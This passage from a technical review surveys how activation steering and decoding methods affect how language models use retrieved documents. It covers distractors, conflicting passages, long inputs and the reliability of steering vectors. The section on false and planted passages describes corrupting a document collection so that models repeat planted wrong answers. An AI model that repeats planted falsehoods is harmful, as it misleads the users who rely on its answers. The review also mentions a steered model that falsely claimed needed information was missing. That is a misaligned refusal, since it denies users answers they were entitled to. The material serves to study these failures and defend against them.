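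Training on examples of the behaviour that steering should preserve did not prevent the distractor losses in Goyal and Daumé's tests above. Their training sets included questions without passages, paired with the remembered answers. One of their five methods also removes from the steering direction the part that it shares with a direction for the behaviour to preserve, but it still lost 10 to 22 points with distractors.

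These control examples taught the models how to handle a missing passage but not an irrelevant one. Adding distractor passages paired with refusals would test the remedy more fairly. That might still not be enough, because a fixed vector is the same whether or not the passage is relevant.

*The Mechanics of Interference* (Giannetti, Trappolini and colleagues, 2026) introduces Lat-Defuse, a method for cases where a model follows a misleading document over a relevant, correct one. It searches for small changes to sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents that correct the answer. On Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models, it corrected up to 94% of the answers that misleading documents had made wrong.

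That is promising evidence that the damage is confined to a few latents. However, 94% is the best result, and it covers only questions on which distractors had caused trouble. It doesn't measure how many good answers the same edits would spoil, or whether the model declines when evidence is missing, since the prompts include a document that supports the right answer.

### Accuracy when nothing conflicts

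A vector can also change correct answers to questions where no passage conflicts with the model's memory. The table breaks down the losses Lou and colleagues found on these questions and adds the results for steering toward memory.

| Dataset | Still correct, steered toward the passage | Still correct, steered toward memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ParaConflict | 85.5% | 98.0% |
| MacNoise | 86.7% | 80.8% |
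| MemoTrap | 91.1% | 84.2% |
| CounterFact | 91.7% | 88.8% |

On three of the four datasets, steering toward memory did more damage than steering toward the passage. Too much reliance on documents can't explain that, so part of the loss probably comes from disturbing the activations in general.

The test apparently used only questions that the models had answered correctly, so steering could only lower the score, and any wrong answers it corrected would not be counted. Goyal and Daumé included both kinds of question and found that steering changed accuracy without a passage by between −7 and +5 points. The two results are compatible if steering makes some correct answers wrong and corrects a similar number of wrong ones. Even then, users who received wrong answers because of steering would be worse off.

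### False and planted passages

The passages in NQ-Swap and ConFiQA are false, so a steering vector that raises a model's scores on these datasets also makes the model repeat more falsehoods. Such a vector would help someone who can add false pages to a document collection.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) shows that telling a model to decline gives it little protection against misleading passages. The study tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the same questions with different passages, and the prompt told them to abstain if the text didn't contain enough information. For the misleading version, software replaced the answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, such as "Anne Archer" instead of the singer Tami Lynn, and mixed that passage with four that lacked the answer.

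The models answered at most 3% of the time when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% of the time on average when given the planted passage. The rate with the passage ranged from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and dataset. Of the answers given with the passage, 63% repeated the planted name and 3% gave the correct one. Asking the models to reason first made little difference.

In a sense, the models had followed their instructions. They were told to check whether the evidence was sufficient, and the planted passage did contain an answer. A steering vector for missing evidence would probably also fail to catch a good forgery.

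Setiawan also asked the model each question a second time without passages. If the model gave a confident answer that disagreed with the passage, the system abstained. This cut the rate of answering from planted passages to 13.3%, but also discarded many correct answers. Like ProbeRAG's probe, this check doesn't distinguish a false passage from a correct update.

Repeating a false claim also changes how a model internally represents the claim's subject. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B false medical evidence in which the treatment was a toaster. A probe that separated medical treatments from other things classified "toaster" as a treatment after about six mentions. Random sentences of similar total length from medical trials did not have this effect.

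### Choosing which source to trust

An alternative to always pushing a model toward its documents is to have it trust them selectively. In *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026), the user's instruction sets the default. In strict mode, the user asks for answers from the passage. In truth mode, the user warns that the passage may be wrong and asks for the correct answer.

Their method, Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD), predicts each word from the user's prompt, from a prompt that says to follow the passage, and from memory without the passage. It combines the predictions as

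new probability ∝ p_prompt · (p_passage / p_memory)^λ

A positive λ favours the passage and a negative one favours memory. Suppose the doctored page names Mary Quant, and the user's prompt gives "Quant" a probability of 60% and "Niccol" 40%. The passage prompt gives "Quant" 90% and "Niccol" 10%, and memory gives the reverse. "Quant" then rises to 93% at λ = 0.5 and falls to 14% at λ = −0.5.

IGD sets λ separately for each word. It leaves the prediction unchanged when the passage and memory largely agree. When they disagree, λ depends on the mode and on how confident each prediction is. In truth mode, IGD favours the passage only if the passage's prediction is more than 2.3 times as confident as memory's. In strict mode, it favours memory only if memory's prediction is more than 9 times as confident as the passage's. A separate filter can replace the whole answer with the remembered one when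 the evidence for memory is strong.

Across five models, IGD raised accuracy on false passages by up to 65.4 points, while preserving or improving the models' ability to follow passages when asked. Supporting both behaviours suits real use better than one fixed preference, since the right behaviour depends on what the user wants. But the tests use invented falsehoods, which favour a method that falls back on memory. If a model's memory is out of date, truth mode could change a correct "Niccol" to the outdated "Johnson".

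IGD also chooses only between the passage and memory, so it does nothing specific to make a model decline. It needs five predictions per word because it averages three wordings of the memory prompt.

Training could instead teach a model to trust documents selectively. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) writes each task in four versions, one with no added text and three with added text that is correct, misleading or irrelevant. The correct and misleading texts match in style, type of source and apparent confidence, so a model can't tell them apart by tone.

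Constantly pushing a model toward truth also has a drawback. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested methods meant to make models more truthful, including two that edit activations, TruthX and ITI (Li and colleagues' method, which shifts attention heads toward truthful answers). The tests gave Llama-2-7B-Chat false facts and asked questions that required several of them. In one example, the prompt includes the false statement that the official language of the United States is German, and the expected answer is "German".

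The unsteered model gave the expected answer 68.5% of the time, compared with 51.9% with ITI and 26.7% with TruthX. TruthX made the model more truthful, raising its score on one version of the TruthfulQA test from 54.6% to 73.9%. ITI made the model less faithful but not noticeably more truthful, with a score of 54.7% on the same test.

A truthfulness method should make a model reject a false claim about German, so part of this decline is a success by another measure. The steering might also have damaged the reasoning these questions need. But the models' word scores fell for the supplied facts and rose for the remembered ones, which supports the researchers' explanation that memory gained influence. Developers who use truthfulness steering should therefore check whether the model still follows corrections in its documents.

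### Passages that contradict each other

If a search returns one report naming Kevin Johnson and another naming Brian Niccol, pushing the model toward its documents favours both names. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 5,781 examples in which the supplied texts conflict. Some require the model to work out which text is right, and others require a balanced summary.

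They found that models favoured whichever text came first. When the texts described different people or things with the same name, the first text accounted for 69% of the total influence on Llama-3.1-8B's summary. To correct this, the researchers recorded the activation for each text alone, averaged these, and subtracted the activation for all the texts together:

u ∝ mean(h for each text alone) − h for all texts together

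Suppose two texts give (4, 0) and (0, 4) separately, with mean (2, 2), and (3, 1) together. The correction points along (−1, 1), away from the first text and toward the second. The researchers averaged both terms over a set of examples to get one fixed direction.

The table compares this rebalancing direction with a general push toward the supplied text.

| Model | Conflict | Unsteered | General push | Rebalancing |
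| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Faulty reasoning | 24.8% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Misinformation | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts that change over time | 19.5% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Faulty reasoning | 35.7% | 42.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Misinformation | 51.8% | 52.6% | 56.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Facts that change over time | 63.2% | 65.5% | 64.1% |

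The general push helped in every row, perhaps because it made the models use more of the text. But it raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on misinformation by less than a point, and Llama still got about two-thirds of all three kinds wrong. Rebalancing did better in five of the six rows, and its 1.4-point deficit in the other could be due to chance. But giving both texts equal weight doesn't show which one is true.

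### Lost details in long inputs

Steering can also make a model overlook the part of a document that it needs. An attention head compares a query vector q from the current position with a key vector k from every position up to it. The score for position j is

score_j = (q·k_j) / √d

where d is the number of entries in each vector. A softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering that adds a vector r to the query at strength m. This changes each score by

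m · (r·k_j) / √d

Only uneven changes matter. If the scores of unimportant words rise more than others, attention drifts away from the important ones.

A longer input can make this worse. Suppose the word with the answer scores 3 and ten other words score 0, so the answer gets 67% of the attention. If steering raises the other ten scores to 1, the answer's share falls to 42%. With 100 other words, the same change cuts the answer's share from 17% to 7%, a much larger proportional loss.

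Luo and colleagues tested this by hiding facts in long texts and asking Llama-3.1-8B to find them while a vector steered it to put its reply in quotation marks.

| Input length in tokens | Unsteered | Steered queries | Steered attention inputs | Steered queries with correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 89.1% | 79.9% | 95.0% |
| 16,000 | 97.8% | 72.6% | 55.7% | 88.2% |

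The correction, called SKOP, removes the parts of the steering vector that move attention from important words to unimportant ones. It applies only to the 20% of attention heads most at risk.

Steering can cause errors that look like justified refusals. In one arithmetic problem, a model steered toward power-seeking responded that the cost of a pizza was missing, although it was in the prompt. A RAG system with the same fault might report that a notice period is missing from a contract when it is clearly there.

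These results suggest that document steering could cause similar damage, but they don't measure it, because the researchers used vectors for formatting and personality and steered every layer. ContextFocus and Lou and colleagues' method each edit only one layer, and a vector toward the passage might even increase the model's attention to the right words. But most tests of such vectors use short passages, which would hide this kind of damage.

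### Why steering fails on some inputs

An average gain can hide answers that got worse. If the share of answers that follow the passage rises by 10 points, steering may have improved 10 answers in every 100, or improved 20 and made 10 worse. Lou and colleagues found that the average rates changed smoothly with steering strength, but the answers to some questions never switched to the desired source.

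Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering vectors are unreliable, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each pair of training examples, Braun compared the difference between the two activations with the final steering vector. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences pointed in similar directions across pairs.

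The average alone can't show this. The differences (3, 0) and (1, 0) average to (2, 0), and so do (3, 3) and (1, −3). The first pair points along the average, with cosines of 1, but the second pair has cosines of only 0.71 and 0.32, so the average represents it poorly.

Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of example had little overlap along the vector. Braun infers that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction describes the behaviour poorly. Rewriting the training prompts didn't solve the problem, since seven types of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

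A developer could run both checks on a vector for document use before any steering, because the checks need only the training activations. Braun's tests did not involve supplied passages, so it is not yet known whether the checks would predict failures when a passage contradicts the model's memory or lacks the answer.
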